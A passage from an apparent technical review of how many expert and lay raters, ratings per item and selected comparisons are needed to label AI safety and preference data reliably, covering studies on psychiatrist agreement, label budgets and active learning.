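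Rubrics also contradict each other. The eight-factor rubric gives its highest actionability score to a tailored, step-by-step plan, and VERA-MH includes coping strategies in best practice. Reese and colleagues mark a response down for any practical advice beyond a referral, because nobody has shown that language models can advise people with psychosis safely. They also mark a response down for encouraging the user to keep talking, whereas clarifying questions raise the active listening score under the eight-factor rubric. Some of these differences reflect the particular dangers of psychosis, but the eight-factor rubric covers psychosis too. Two panels using different rubrics could each have perfect internal agreement and still produce labels that train preference models in opposite directions.

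General safety data shows the same effect. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how researchers relabelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, under a stricter policy. Many labels flipped where a response gave neutral facts that someone could use to do harm. The original labellers had judged whether the response neutralised the risk, while under the new policy the test was whether it could enable harm. *CourtGuard* attributes the flips to this systematic difference rather than to random noise.

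### Lay raters and experts

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, measured how often crowdworkers agreed when they compared responses instead of rating them. When they judged safety and helpfulness separately, they agreed on 66.5% of safety comparisons and 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons. When they gave one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7%. If the responses appeared in random order and ties were rare, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.23.

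If one clean label is worth 1/kappa noisy ones, as a simple error model assumes, a developer would need 4.3 overall preference labels but only 3.0 safety labels to match one clean label. Asking about safety separately would therefore reduce the number of labels a safety preference model needs by about 30%. It would also separate disagreement about what is safe from disagreement about how to weigh safety against helpfulness, since crowdworkers who agree that a refusal is safer and less helpful may still disagree about whether it is better.

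Researchers checked 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of those they checked when crowdworkers answered separate questions, but fewer than 80% when crowdworkers answered a single question. Approval is a looser test than agreement. If each crowdworker were right 90% of the time and made independent errors, two of them would agree on 82% of comparisons, well above the measured rate. The researchers probably approved some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so a high approval rate doesn't mean that experts and lay raters would give the same pairs the same labels.

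For the later *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) combined 28 full-time crowdworkers with AI assistance, which they say made labels more consistent than in an earlier project. But dividing a question into narrower parts helps only when raters can tell the parts apart. The workers sorted harms into 19 categories, some of which overlapped, such as economic crime and white-collar crime, and differences between workers made those category labels inconsistent.

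Training can change how people judge, even when they lack professional expertise. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) tested raters against an AI judge on 209 comparisons covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and similar tasks. In-house raters with several rounds of training agreed with the judge 64% of the time, and raters hired from the public agreed 44% of the time. Ties were allowed, so random answers would have agreed about a third of the time. Agreement with an AI judge doesn't show that the raters were right, and none of the tasks concerned clinical safety.

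None of these studies gave the same safety comparisons to psychiatrists and lay raters. The two lay raters, who had a kappa of 0.80, were checking for specific features that experts had chosen, while the three psychiatrists, who had an ICC of 0.27, were judging quality on broad scales. These figures therefore don't show that lay raters are better raters than psychiatrists.

Experts can agree less often than lay raters and still label more accurately. Suppose lay raters pick whichever reply contains a crisis number. They agree on 95% of comparisons, but the reply with the number is safer only 70% of the time. Psychiatrists consider the whole reply and are right 85% of the time, with independent errors, so they agree on only about 75% of comparisons. The majority vote of three psychiatrists is then right 94% of the time, while that of three lay raters stays near 70% because they make the same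 mistakes. A developer who chose raters by their agreement would pick the less accurate group.

This advantage is hard to prove in mental health because researchers rarely learn what happened to a user after a reply, and here the users were invented. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Expertise is more likely to improve labels on points someone can check, such as whether a reply misstates a drug's effects, than on predictions of what an unseen user will do.

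### Error or professional difference

The studies support two views of expert disagreement. The first is that it is mostly error, which better questions and training will reduce. The best evidence for this view is that clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed fairly closely about suicide risk. The pattern of dissent also looks more like uneven application of a rubric than a conflict of values. In 113 cases, two clinicians agreed and one dissented. The psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of these, compared with the 38 or so expected if all three had been equally likely to dissent. The counsellors and therapists may have found the rubric harder to apply, although differences between the professions could produce the same pattern.

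Labels can still be useful when raters don't fully agree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human raters labelled borderline prompts that an existing safety classifier had got wrong. Pairs of raters reached a kappa of only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful. Yet when researchers replaced the dataset's original labels with the raters' combined labels, a new classifier's average F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

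On the other view, experts disagree because they hold different and defensible ideas about care. Jafari and colleagues found that A rated higher than C in 52% of cases and lower in only 15%, a gap that random errors couldn't produce. The psychiatrists had already practised together and could explain their standards. More discussion might have brought their ratings closer, but Jafari and colleagues argue that such agreement could reflect pressure to conform. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The article gives no figures, so the poll is weak support. Field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, provide better evidence. Clinicians' kappas in those trials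 ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder.

Consistent differences between raters may reflect habit rather than principle. Someone might consistently avoid giving top marks, for example, and a calibration session might change that habit without changing any clinical belief. The interviews are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they took place after the rating was finished, and people can find good reasons for scores they have already given. Most importantly, each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the psychiatrists would have agreed with themselves. If C had rated the same reply twice, any difference between the two scores would have reflected C's inconsistency rather than C's philosophy.

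The VERA-MH result doesn't refute the second view either. All six clinicians worked for the company whose researchers ran the study, they received feedback during the study, and they used a form that already included answers to many questions on which psychiatrists differ. Their agreement shows that clinicians can learn to apply one standard, but clinicians elsewhere might not choose that standard.

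A single experiment could separate the explanations for expert disagreement much better. The same experts would compare pairs of replies, answer specific questions about each reply, and repeat a sample of both tasks a month later. If they contradicted their own earlier answers, the developer would need clearer questions or more ratings. If they agreed on the specific questions and repeated their own choices but still preferred different replies, they would be weighing the considerations differently, and more ratings from the same people would not change that.

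Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that trained psychiatrists can seriously disagree even when they share a rubric. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293) because it is based on thousands of ratings, but it applies only to these three people. Their average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.29 points. If strictness is normally distributed among psychiatrists, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation across all psychiatrists runs from 0.15 to 1.8 points.

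The share of psychiatrists who hold each outlook is just as uncertain. One of the three insisted on an explicit AI disclaimer. Even if the three were a random sample, that would be compatible with anywhere from 1% to 91% of psychiatrists agreeing. Jafari told Stanford HAI that it doesn't matter whether a developer has 3, 10 or 1,000 experts if they disagree, since averaging won't reveal a true answer. But a larger panel would show whether C's standard belongs to a small minority or to most psychiatrists, which a developer needs to know before deciding whose standard to follow.

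## How many raters, per item and in total

Averaging several experts' ratings of the same response gives a steadier score, because their chance errors partly cancel. Recruiting more experts makes the dataset depend less on any one person's habits. A developer can do either without the other. Three clinicians can all rate every response (k = 3 raters per response, R = 3 in total), or sixty can divide the responses among themselves (k = 1, R = 60).

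### Ratings per item

A single rater's reliability, r, is the ICC, T/(T + E), where T is the variance of the responses' true values and E is the variance of the raters' random errors. Averaging k ratings leaves T unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is therefore T/(T + E/k), which rearranges into a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

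reliability of the mean of k ratings = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When psychiatrists rated chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues, their ratings were most consistent for active listening (single-rater ICC 0.295) and least consistent for boundaries (0.087). To reach a reliability of 0.8, a developer would need about 10 ratings of each response for active listening and about 42 for boundaries.

| Reliability of one rater | Mean of 3 ratings | Mean of 10 ratings | Ratings needed for 0.8 | Ratings needed for 0.9 |
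|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 42 | 95 |
| 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 4 | 9 |

Collecting 42 ratings for each of the 360 responses in that study would take 15,120 ratings instead of 1,080. Rewriting the question until one rater reaches 0.5 would cut the requirement to 4 ratings per response, and is usually far cheaper than hiring ten times as many psychiatrists.

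The formula holds only if raters' errors are random and independent. Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.295, and 0.10 of that comes from a habit all the raters share, such as giving higher scores to any reply that contains a crisis-line number. The average of ten ratings still has a reliability of 0.81, but safety accounts for only 53% of the variation in that average. Adding more raters with the same habit could raise that share to at most 66%.

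A reliable average doesn't remove differences in outlook either. If psychiatrists are split over AI disclaimers, a second group of 42 would produce nearly the same average as the first, but few psychiatrists in either group would give that score themselves.

### One label each, or several

A developer who can collect 3,000 test labels can get one label for each of 3,000 items or three labels for each of 1,000 items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this choice for deciding which of two binary classifiers is more accurate. They define an item's correct label as the one that most of the rater population would give. Their theorem also covers two preference models tested on the same pairs, since each model picks one of the two responses.

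They prove that, when the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. The intuition comes from comparing what a majority vote gains with what it costs. If each label is right 80% of the time, a true lead of 10 percentage points shows up as 6 points on average. A majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, so the lead shows up as 7.9 points, or 1.32 times as much. In general, with q for the probability that a label is right, three votes multiply the visible lead by

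1 + 2q(1 − q)

Taking the majority vote of three raters increases a label's margin over chance by a factor of at most 1.5, which it approaches when labels are barely better than guesses. Testing on three times as many items with one label each reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so single labels are better at every level of label accuracy. With five votes, the gain is at most 1.88, less than the factor of √5, or 2.24, from testing on five times as many items.

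The proof uses a more exact tool, Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of picking the wrong classifier falls as the test set grows. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets. They calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and a single label per item was consistently best.

One exception to the theorem concerns rare harms. The theorem assumes that new items cost little, but a severe suicide-risk conversation may be hard to find. Suppose labels are right 84% of the time, as 73% agreement between raters would imply under a simple error model. By the same reasoning as above, three labels per item are better than one when finding and preparing an item costs more than about 2.3 times as much as one label. If someone has to read a hundred conversations to find one severe case, it makes sense to have several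 experts label that case.

Translation research supports collecting one rating per item for more detailed judgments. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators rated each of 181 documents. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings and checked how often two studies ranked the systems consistently. Rankings were always more stable when studies used one rating per document than when they used two ratings per document on half as many documents.

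Their agreement figures help explain this. Two English–Chinese translators ranked the systems quite differently on a single document, with an average rank correlation of 0.29, but the correlation was 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Much of the disagreement about individual documents averaged out across documents, without repeated ratings of each one. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per document and looked only at rankings, so their result doesn't show how to measure the quality of a single system.

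### Matching the majority or capturing the spread

Other researchers recommend far more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the cheapest combination of N and k that reliably distinguishes two AI models. One of their datasets, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The others covered toxic comments, offensive text and tweets about jobs.

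They fitted a statistical model to each dataset to generate ratings for any number of items and any number of ratings per item. They also simulated two AI models, one whose answers had the same distribution as the human ratings and one whose distribution had some random noise mixed in. For every dataset, at least one measure distinguished the two models with no more than 1,000 ratings in total. The design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 per item, and therefore fewer than 100 items.

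The apparent conflict with Dorner and Hardt comes largely from differences in what the test measures. Suppose 55% of clinicians would call one conversation unsafe and 95% would say the same of another. A model that gives both a 95% probability of being unsafe matches the majority on both but misses the split among clinicians on the first. One rating per conversation will usually not reveal this mistake, since both ratings will probably be "unsafe". With 20 ratings each, the developer would see about 11 "unsafe" votes on the first and 19 on the second. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) therefore recommends adding items when the aim is to match the majority, and raters when the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

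Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found the same division with numerical ratings. When they measured the average distance between a model's ratings and the human average, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items. When they only counted how often one model came closer than the other, extra items helped more, because a small change in the human average rarely changes which model is closer. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference in average distance, or 25,000 ratings in total, compared with the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree*. These totals depend heavily on the measure and on how different the two models are, so neither is a general minimum.

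These simulations probably overstate how many human ratings a preference model's test needs. Whenever the researchers increased k, they also drew more answers per item from each simulated AI model. Some of the improvement therefore came from measuring the models' random variation more precisely, which requires no experts. A preference model normally has no such variation, because it gives a response the same score every time.

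A developer can also test a preference model's probabilities with one label per comparison, using log loss, the penalty used in training. Averaged over many comparisons, log loss is lowest for the model whose probabilities match how raters split. The developer needs repeated ratings to learn which particular comparisons divide experts, for example to send those cases to a human reviewer.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how far extra ratings improve predictions on three dialogue datasets labelled for emotion. On one of them, the first additional rating of an item reduced the log loss by 0.583 nats and the next by only 0.221. But when the aim was to cover many items on a fixed budget, spreading the ratings out beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and was significantly better in 14.

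### Repeated labels in training

The theorem about single labels applies to testing, and the evidence on training is less clear. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues, in which some decision-tree models learned more from repeated labels than from new examples when the labels were very noisy. They also cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found the opposite for fine-tuning modern language models at realistic noise levels, which is much closer to training a preference model.

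New pairs have another advantage in training because they can show the model situations it hasn't seen. In the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, only new pairs raised the maximum gain possible for a trained assistant. Repeated labels are still useful for finding ambiguous pairs, and Wang and colleagues used them this way before filtering their dataset.

If a developer collects several labels per item, it is usually better to keep the disagreement than to reduce it to a majority label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on the split of opinion in samples of only three raters predicted human opinion better than one trained on majority labels.

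Kohli measured how closely a model's probabilities matched the split among human raters, and how well it identified the items they disagreed about. He repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a larger safety dataset of 990 conversations, each rated by at least 58 people. The table shows how much of the improvement over majority labels remained with fewer ratings per item.

| Ratings per training item | Sentences: matching the split | Sentences: finding disputed items | DICES-990: matching the split | DICES-990: finding disputed items |
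|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About 10 ratings per item were enough to match the split among raters fairly well, but finding disputed items took 20 to 50. On the sentence data, models trained on the full split predicted the majority label with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for models trained on majority labels, a difference that could easily be chance.

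These percentages don't show how to spend a fixed budget, because Kohli kept the number of items the same throughout. Ten ratings per item cost ten times as much as one, and he didn't test whether ten times as many items would have helped more. He also used all the available ratings to decide when to stop training, so a project with only 10 per item might do somewhat worse. He calls the DICES-990 result exploratory because that dataset differed from the other in too many ways for a clean comparison.

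More ratings per item don't always improve accuracy. In *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, Kadasi and Singh (2023) trained five older language models on sentence data from the same source, with 1 to 100 ratings per item. On one dataset, two models were most accurate with three ratings per item. On another, one model stopped improving at about 20. The accuracy gap between the best and worst number of ratings averaged 3 points on one dataset and 18 on another. Even the 18-point gap is hard to interpret, because they also increased the ratings per item in the test data, so some of the rise in accuracy may reflect cleaner test labels.

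### The number of different people

So far, the calculations have treated ratings as if each came from a new person. In practice, one clinician may rate hundreds of responses, and her strictness affects all of them. If a developer wants to report an assistant's average safety score and shares the work equally among the raters, the variance of that average is

variance of the mean = σ²(rater)/R + σ²(item)/N + σ²(residual)/(Nk)

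The rater term measures how much raters differ in overall strictness, and the item term measures how much responses differ in safety. The residual term covers everything else, including slips and disagreements about particular responses. Adding items reduces the item and residual terms, but only adding raters reduces the rater term.

Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a 5-point scale. The mean score from three raters then has a standard error of at least 0.5/√3, or 0.29 points, however many items they rate. For a 95% margin of error of 0.2 points, the developer needs (1.96 × 0.5/0.2)², or about 24 raters, even with unlimited items. The table also assumes item and residual standard deviations of 0.8 points each.

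| Raters (R) | Items (N) | Ratings per item (k) | Total ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 3 | 1,080 | ±0.57 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 3 | 10,800 | ±0.57 |
| 24 | 360 | 3 | 1,080 | ±0.22 |
| 24 | 1,080 | 1 | 1,080 | ±0.21 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same three people does not visibly change the margin. Dividing the original 1,080 ratings among 24 people cuts it by more than half, although each person rates only 45 responses. With 24 raters, it hardly matters whether each item gets one rating or three.

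The standard deviation of 0.5 is only an assumption, and the required number of raters grows with its square. The average ratings of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had a standard deviation of 0.29 points across all factors and 0.91 for boundaries. By the same calculation, a margin of 0.2 points would take about 8 raters for all factors together and about 79 for boundaries.

Collecting comparisons instead of ratings removes differences in strictness from the rater term, but not differences in taste, such as how often each clinician prefers the more cautious reply.

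Measuring how common a view is within the profession takes still more people. To estimate the share of psychiatrists who insist on an AI disclaimer to within 10 percentage points, a developer would have to ask about 96 of them. With 24, the margin is about 20 points. Each person could answer in a minute, though, so the survey need not cost much.

### When the same raters judge both systems

Rater bias matters much less when a developer only wants to know which of two systems is better and the same clinicians rate both. If a strict clinician takes half a point off every response, the difference between the systems stays the same. But if three clinicians rate one system and three others rate the second, and strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then variation in strictness alone gives the difference between the average scores a standard error of 0.41 points.

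Riley and colleagues compared simulated studies in which the same translator rated every system's version of a document with simulated studies that didn't require this. Using the same rater for each document roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking in the English–German data and helped considerably in the English–Chinese data. When different raters have already judged different systems, a developer can partly correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from her scores and dividing by her standard deviation. This made rankings noticeably more stable in both datasets.

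Rater bias cancels only when it affects both systems equally. A psychiatrist who penalises any reply without a disclaimer will favour an assistant that always includes one. If raters differ in how much they care about disclaimers, that difference remains in the comparison, and only more raters can average it out. Bias also doesn't cancel when a developer compares one assistant's score with a fixed safety threshold.

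Having the same clinicians label both the training and the test data could distort a comparison between two preference models, since a model that has copied their habits would score higher. Dorner and Hardt warn that their theorem can fail for a similar reason, when the worse of two classifiers has learned the errors in the test labels, for example by training on part of the test set. A developer who wants to generalise beyond one panel should therefore recruit different people to label the test set.

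### Simulations that keep track of each rater

Most simulations of rating budgets have ignored that one person rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of accounting for this. DICES suits this test because every rater judged every conversation. They drew a new set of raters for each conversation in one version of the simulation and used the same set for all conversations in the other. In both, they randomly altered 30% of the weaker AI model's responses and looked for the smallest budget that could show that this model was worse.

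| Measure | New raters for each conversation: total ratings | New raters for each conversation: best k | Same raters throughout: total ratings | Same raters throughout: best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Mean absolute error in the share of each label | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance between the splits | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |

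When the simulation kept the same raters throughout, the best k rose from 40 to 100 for the two measures that depend on the full spread of opinion. For accuracy, it stayed at 40, but the evidence that one model was worse weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045. Keeping the same raters had a clearer effect on the number of ratings needed when the researchers altered only 20% of the responses. Detecting the difference by mean absolute error then took 2,500 ratings, up from 1,000 with new raters for each conversation. Detecting it by accuracy took 25,000 ratings with new raters, and even 50,000 weren't enough with the same raters.

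They saw a similar effect in a dataset of toxic comments, where each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Simulations that treat every rating as independent can therefore make a test seem much more powerful than it is.

The best k was 100, the largest value the researchers tried, so the true optimum could be higher. More importantly, when the same people rate every conversation, k and R are the same number, so the simulation can't show whether the improvement came from having 100 ratings per conversation or 100 different people. The variance formula suggests that much of it came from having 100 different people. If so, 100 raters who each judge ten different conversations might do as well for some purposes, but the researchers didn't test that design.

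With k = 100, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the weaker model's errors occurred at random across all conversations. A real assistant might fail only when a user hints at suicide without mentioning it, and ten conversations could easily include no such user. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a test needs many raters, but it gives little evidence that a few items are enough.

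Even for accuracy, the best number of raters per item (k) varied widely between datasets. With new raters for each item, it was 1 for toxic comments, 40 for DICES and 100 for a cross-cultural dataset on offensive language. The higher values don't necessarily contradict Dorner and Hardt, because each AI model's answer here was a majority vote over k responses, so raising k changed the models' answers as well as the human labels. The low value for toxic comments may also be misleading, because that dataset has only five raters per comment. When DICES was reduced to five raters per item, its results began to resemble those for toxic comments.

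None of these datasets used clinicians, so a clinical project has to measure how much its own raters' scores vary. It could begin by asking ten clinicians to rate the same 40 responses. If their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the profession's standard deviation would run from about 0.34 to 0.91. A margin of 0.2 points could require from 12 to 80 raters. Because that range is so wide, the developer would do best to recruit in stages and recalculate the number needed after each group has rated the 40 responses.

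## Choosing which examples experts label

A developer also has to choose which conversations its experts read, however many experts it recruits. If 1% of conversations involve a severe risk and the developer draws 1,000 at random, about 10 will be severe, though the number could easily be 4 or 17 by chance. At five minutes per conversation, the experts would read for 83 hours and spend only about 50 minutes of that on severe cases. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who moderate advertisements at Google, list the rarity of offensive content and the cost of human labels among their main obstacles.

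A model needs some safe examples, but most soon add little to its training. A label that confirms a 99% prediction produces a training signal of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a label on an example with a 50% prediction. Active learning uses the model's current predictions to choose which examples people label next.

### Google's method for advertisements

Krause and Chang describe how Google selected a few hundred advertisements for experts from a pool that could run to hundreds of billions:

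1. A general language model reads a description of the violation, such as clickbait, and labels every advertisement in the pool. It has seen at most a few examples, so it misses many violations.
2. The developers group similar advertisements into clusters, separately for those the model called clickbait and those it called benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
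3. In the overlaps, they look for advertisements that lie closest together but have opposite labels, and send these pairs to experts. If there are too many to review, they favour pairs that cover more of the pool.
4. They split the experts' labels at random into a training set and a test set, and fine-tune the model on the training set.
5. They repeat the process with the new model until it agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or until its agreement stops rising.

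Every model stopped improving before it reached the experts' level, after six rounds on the easier of two tasks and five on the harder one. About 40% of the selected advertisements were violations, so the roughly 400 training examples for the easier task included about 160 violations. A random sample of the same size would have included about four if 1% of advertisements were violations.

For comparison, Krause and Chang fine-tuned the same two models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, roughly 5% of which were violations. The table gives agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

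| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model's kappa was 55–65% higher with 250 to 450 expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model only matched its earlier results, but it did so with far fewer labels.

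### What the comparison leaves open

Even the best models were far from good enough to replace an expert. If 40% of the advertisements are violations and a model flags 40%, a kappa of 0.56 means that the model agrees with an expert on 79% of them, and a kappa of 0.38 means 70%. Two experts agree on about 90%, and a model that called every advertisement benign would agree with an expert on 60%. The larger model, which was trained without the crowdworkers' labels, scored slightly below the crowdworkers.

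The experiment also changed several things at once. The new labels came from experts, covered confusing examples, and included eight times the share of violations. To separate these effects, Google would have needed to train one model on 400 randomly chosen expert labels and another on crowd labels for the selected advertisements. Krause and Chang attribute much of the improvement to label quality. In their experience, selected labels reliably beat crowd labels only when experts agree with a kappa above 0.8. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues agreed far less than that, so a clinical team that copied the selection method without first improving its questions might gain little.

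The test favoured the selected labels too, because the test examples came from the same selection process. A model trained on data with 5% violations tends to flag very little. If the two sets differed only in their share of violations, an advertisement with a 50% chance of being a violation in the 40% set would get a probability of about 7% from that model. Lowering its threshold for flagging might have recovered part of the difference without any expert labels. The test sets were also small. With 250 test labels, a kappa of 0.56 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11. With 150 labels, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of about 0.15, which is as large as the gain on the harder task.

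Krause and Chang's experiments reduced training data by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction claimed in their article's title refers to Google's production systems, for which the article gives no results. Counting every expert judgment, including both judgments per example and those for the test set, lowers the reduction to about 77-fold on the easier task and 125-fold on the harder one. Krause and Chang also don't report how the crowd-trained models performed with fewer labels. If 10,000 crowd labels would have worked as well as 100,000, much of the reduction came from comparing against a model trained on more crowd labels than it needed.

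Finally, these were safety classifiers, which need to find one border between violations and everything else, so labels near that border suit them well. A preference model has to rank responses on both sides of the border and estimate how far apart they are. It has to do this even for the unusual responses an assistant produces once a developer trains it against the model's score, and a few hundred borderline examples give the model little information about those.

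### Near ties and large gaps

Developers who select comparisons for a preference model have a choice that doesn't arise in the classifier work. They can ask experts to label pairs the model scores almost equally, where its prediction is uncertain, or pairs with a large predicted gap, which give clear examples of good and bad responses.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a standard result from statistics to weigh the two. When a preference model's score is a weighted sum of features, the information that one label carries about the weights, called Fisher information, is the squared difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater prefers the first response. The second factor is largest for a near tie, at 0.25. The first factor is largest when the responses differ most. With a single feature whose weight is 1,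 the gap in score equals the difference in the feature, and the two factors combine like this:

| Gap in score | Chance of the expected choice | p(1 − p) | Squared difference | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 25 | 0.17 |

A label gives the most information when the gap is about 2.4 points. To learn the weight equally well, a developer needs seven times as many labels at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 2. Shen, Sun and Ton therefore recommend pairs with moderate gaps. They compare a pair with an extreme gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

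A preference model that uses many features can give two very different responses the same score. For example, one reply may be much warmer and the other much clearer about where to get help. A label on that pair is very informative because it shows how the rater weighs warmth against clarity. D-optimal design selects batches of such pairs that together provide information about every direction in the feature space. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules on two datasets, with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design methods, applied to the features just before the model's final layer, gave the best and most stable results.

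Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design keeps reducing uncertainty that no longer matters. If the model estimates a gap of 3 points, give or take 2, the first response is almost certainly better, and the developer can stop asking. If it estimates 0.2, give or take 0.5, the order is still open, even though the estimate is more precise. Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

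margin of error − size of the estimated gap

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reach nearly the opposite rule. Their DeltaUCB method picks the two responses with the largest plausible gap, which amounts to maximising

margin of error + size of the estimated gap

and gives 5 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. Both rules favour pairs about which the model is uncertain. They disagree on whether a large predicted gap counts for or against a pair.

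The teams disagree partly because they have different goals. Zhao and Jun want a model that orders every pair in a pool correctly, so they collect labels for pairs whose order is in doubt. Melikidze and colleagues want datasets that produce good preference models and assistants. They argue that comparing two similarly strong answers gives a noisy signal, while comparing answers that differ greatly in quality gives a clear one.

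Selecting near ties has a further drawback for safety labels. A model may score two replies equally because its training data contained nothing like them, or because clinicians are split. A few labels will fix the first problem, but no number will resolve a split among clinicians, so a rule that looks for small gaps could select the same question indefinitely. It would also concentrate the dataset on the cases where each rater's habits matter most, so a project that selects near ties needs more raters (R). Zhao and Jun cite earlier methods that model each labeller's expertise to choose the rater along with the comparison.

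### The guarantee and its price

Zhao and Jun's main result is an upper limit on the number of labels a developer needs for the model to order every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. The limit depends on the actual gaps in the pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered the worst case. The number of labels a pair needs grows roughly as one over the square of its gap.

In an example from their proofs, 50 pairs each test a separate feature, 49 with a gap of 1 point and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule based only on margins of error spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. Leaving out constants, that comes to 50/0.1², or 5,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's practical rule drops each pair once its order is settled, so it needs only about 50 + 1/0.1², or 150.

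The general guarantee applies to a more elaborate method. When the gaps are bounded, the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the minimum any method could need. The other terms are enormous: for 50 features and 1,000 pairs, the formula for the initial stage alone gives tens of millions of labels. In their simulation, Zhao and Jun used five labels per feature at that stage. The theorem shows which pairs are worth labeling, but it can't be used to set a budget. The guarantee also requires ordering every pair correctly, however close, and a developer has little reason to pay psychiatrists to find out whether 51% or 49% of them prefer a reply.

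### How much selection has saved

Zhao and Jun tested their practical rule on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, selecting labels in batches of 50. The labels came from people, but only a final layer was trained, using fixed features from a small language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate preference models than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. When the preference models were used to choose the best of eight replies, some of the differences between rules were within the margin of error.

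Melikidze and colleagues worked on a larger scale, collecting responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models. They predicted a score and a margin of error for every response, selected one pair per prompt to be labelled, and used the labels to update the predictions. An AI judge did all the labelling, with no human raters. It scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The table shows the gains over an untrained starting model for a preference model tested on RewardBench 2 and for an assistant trained directly on the comparisons.

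| Pair selected | Gain for the preference model | Gain for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | 0.100 | 0.137 |

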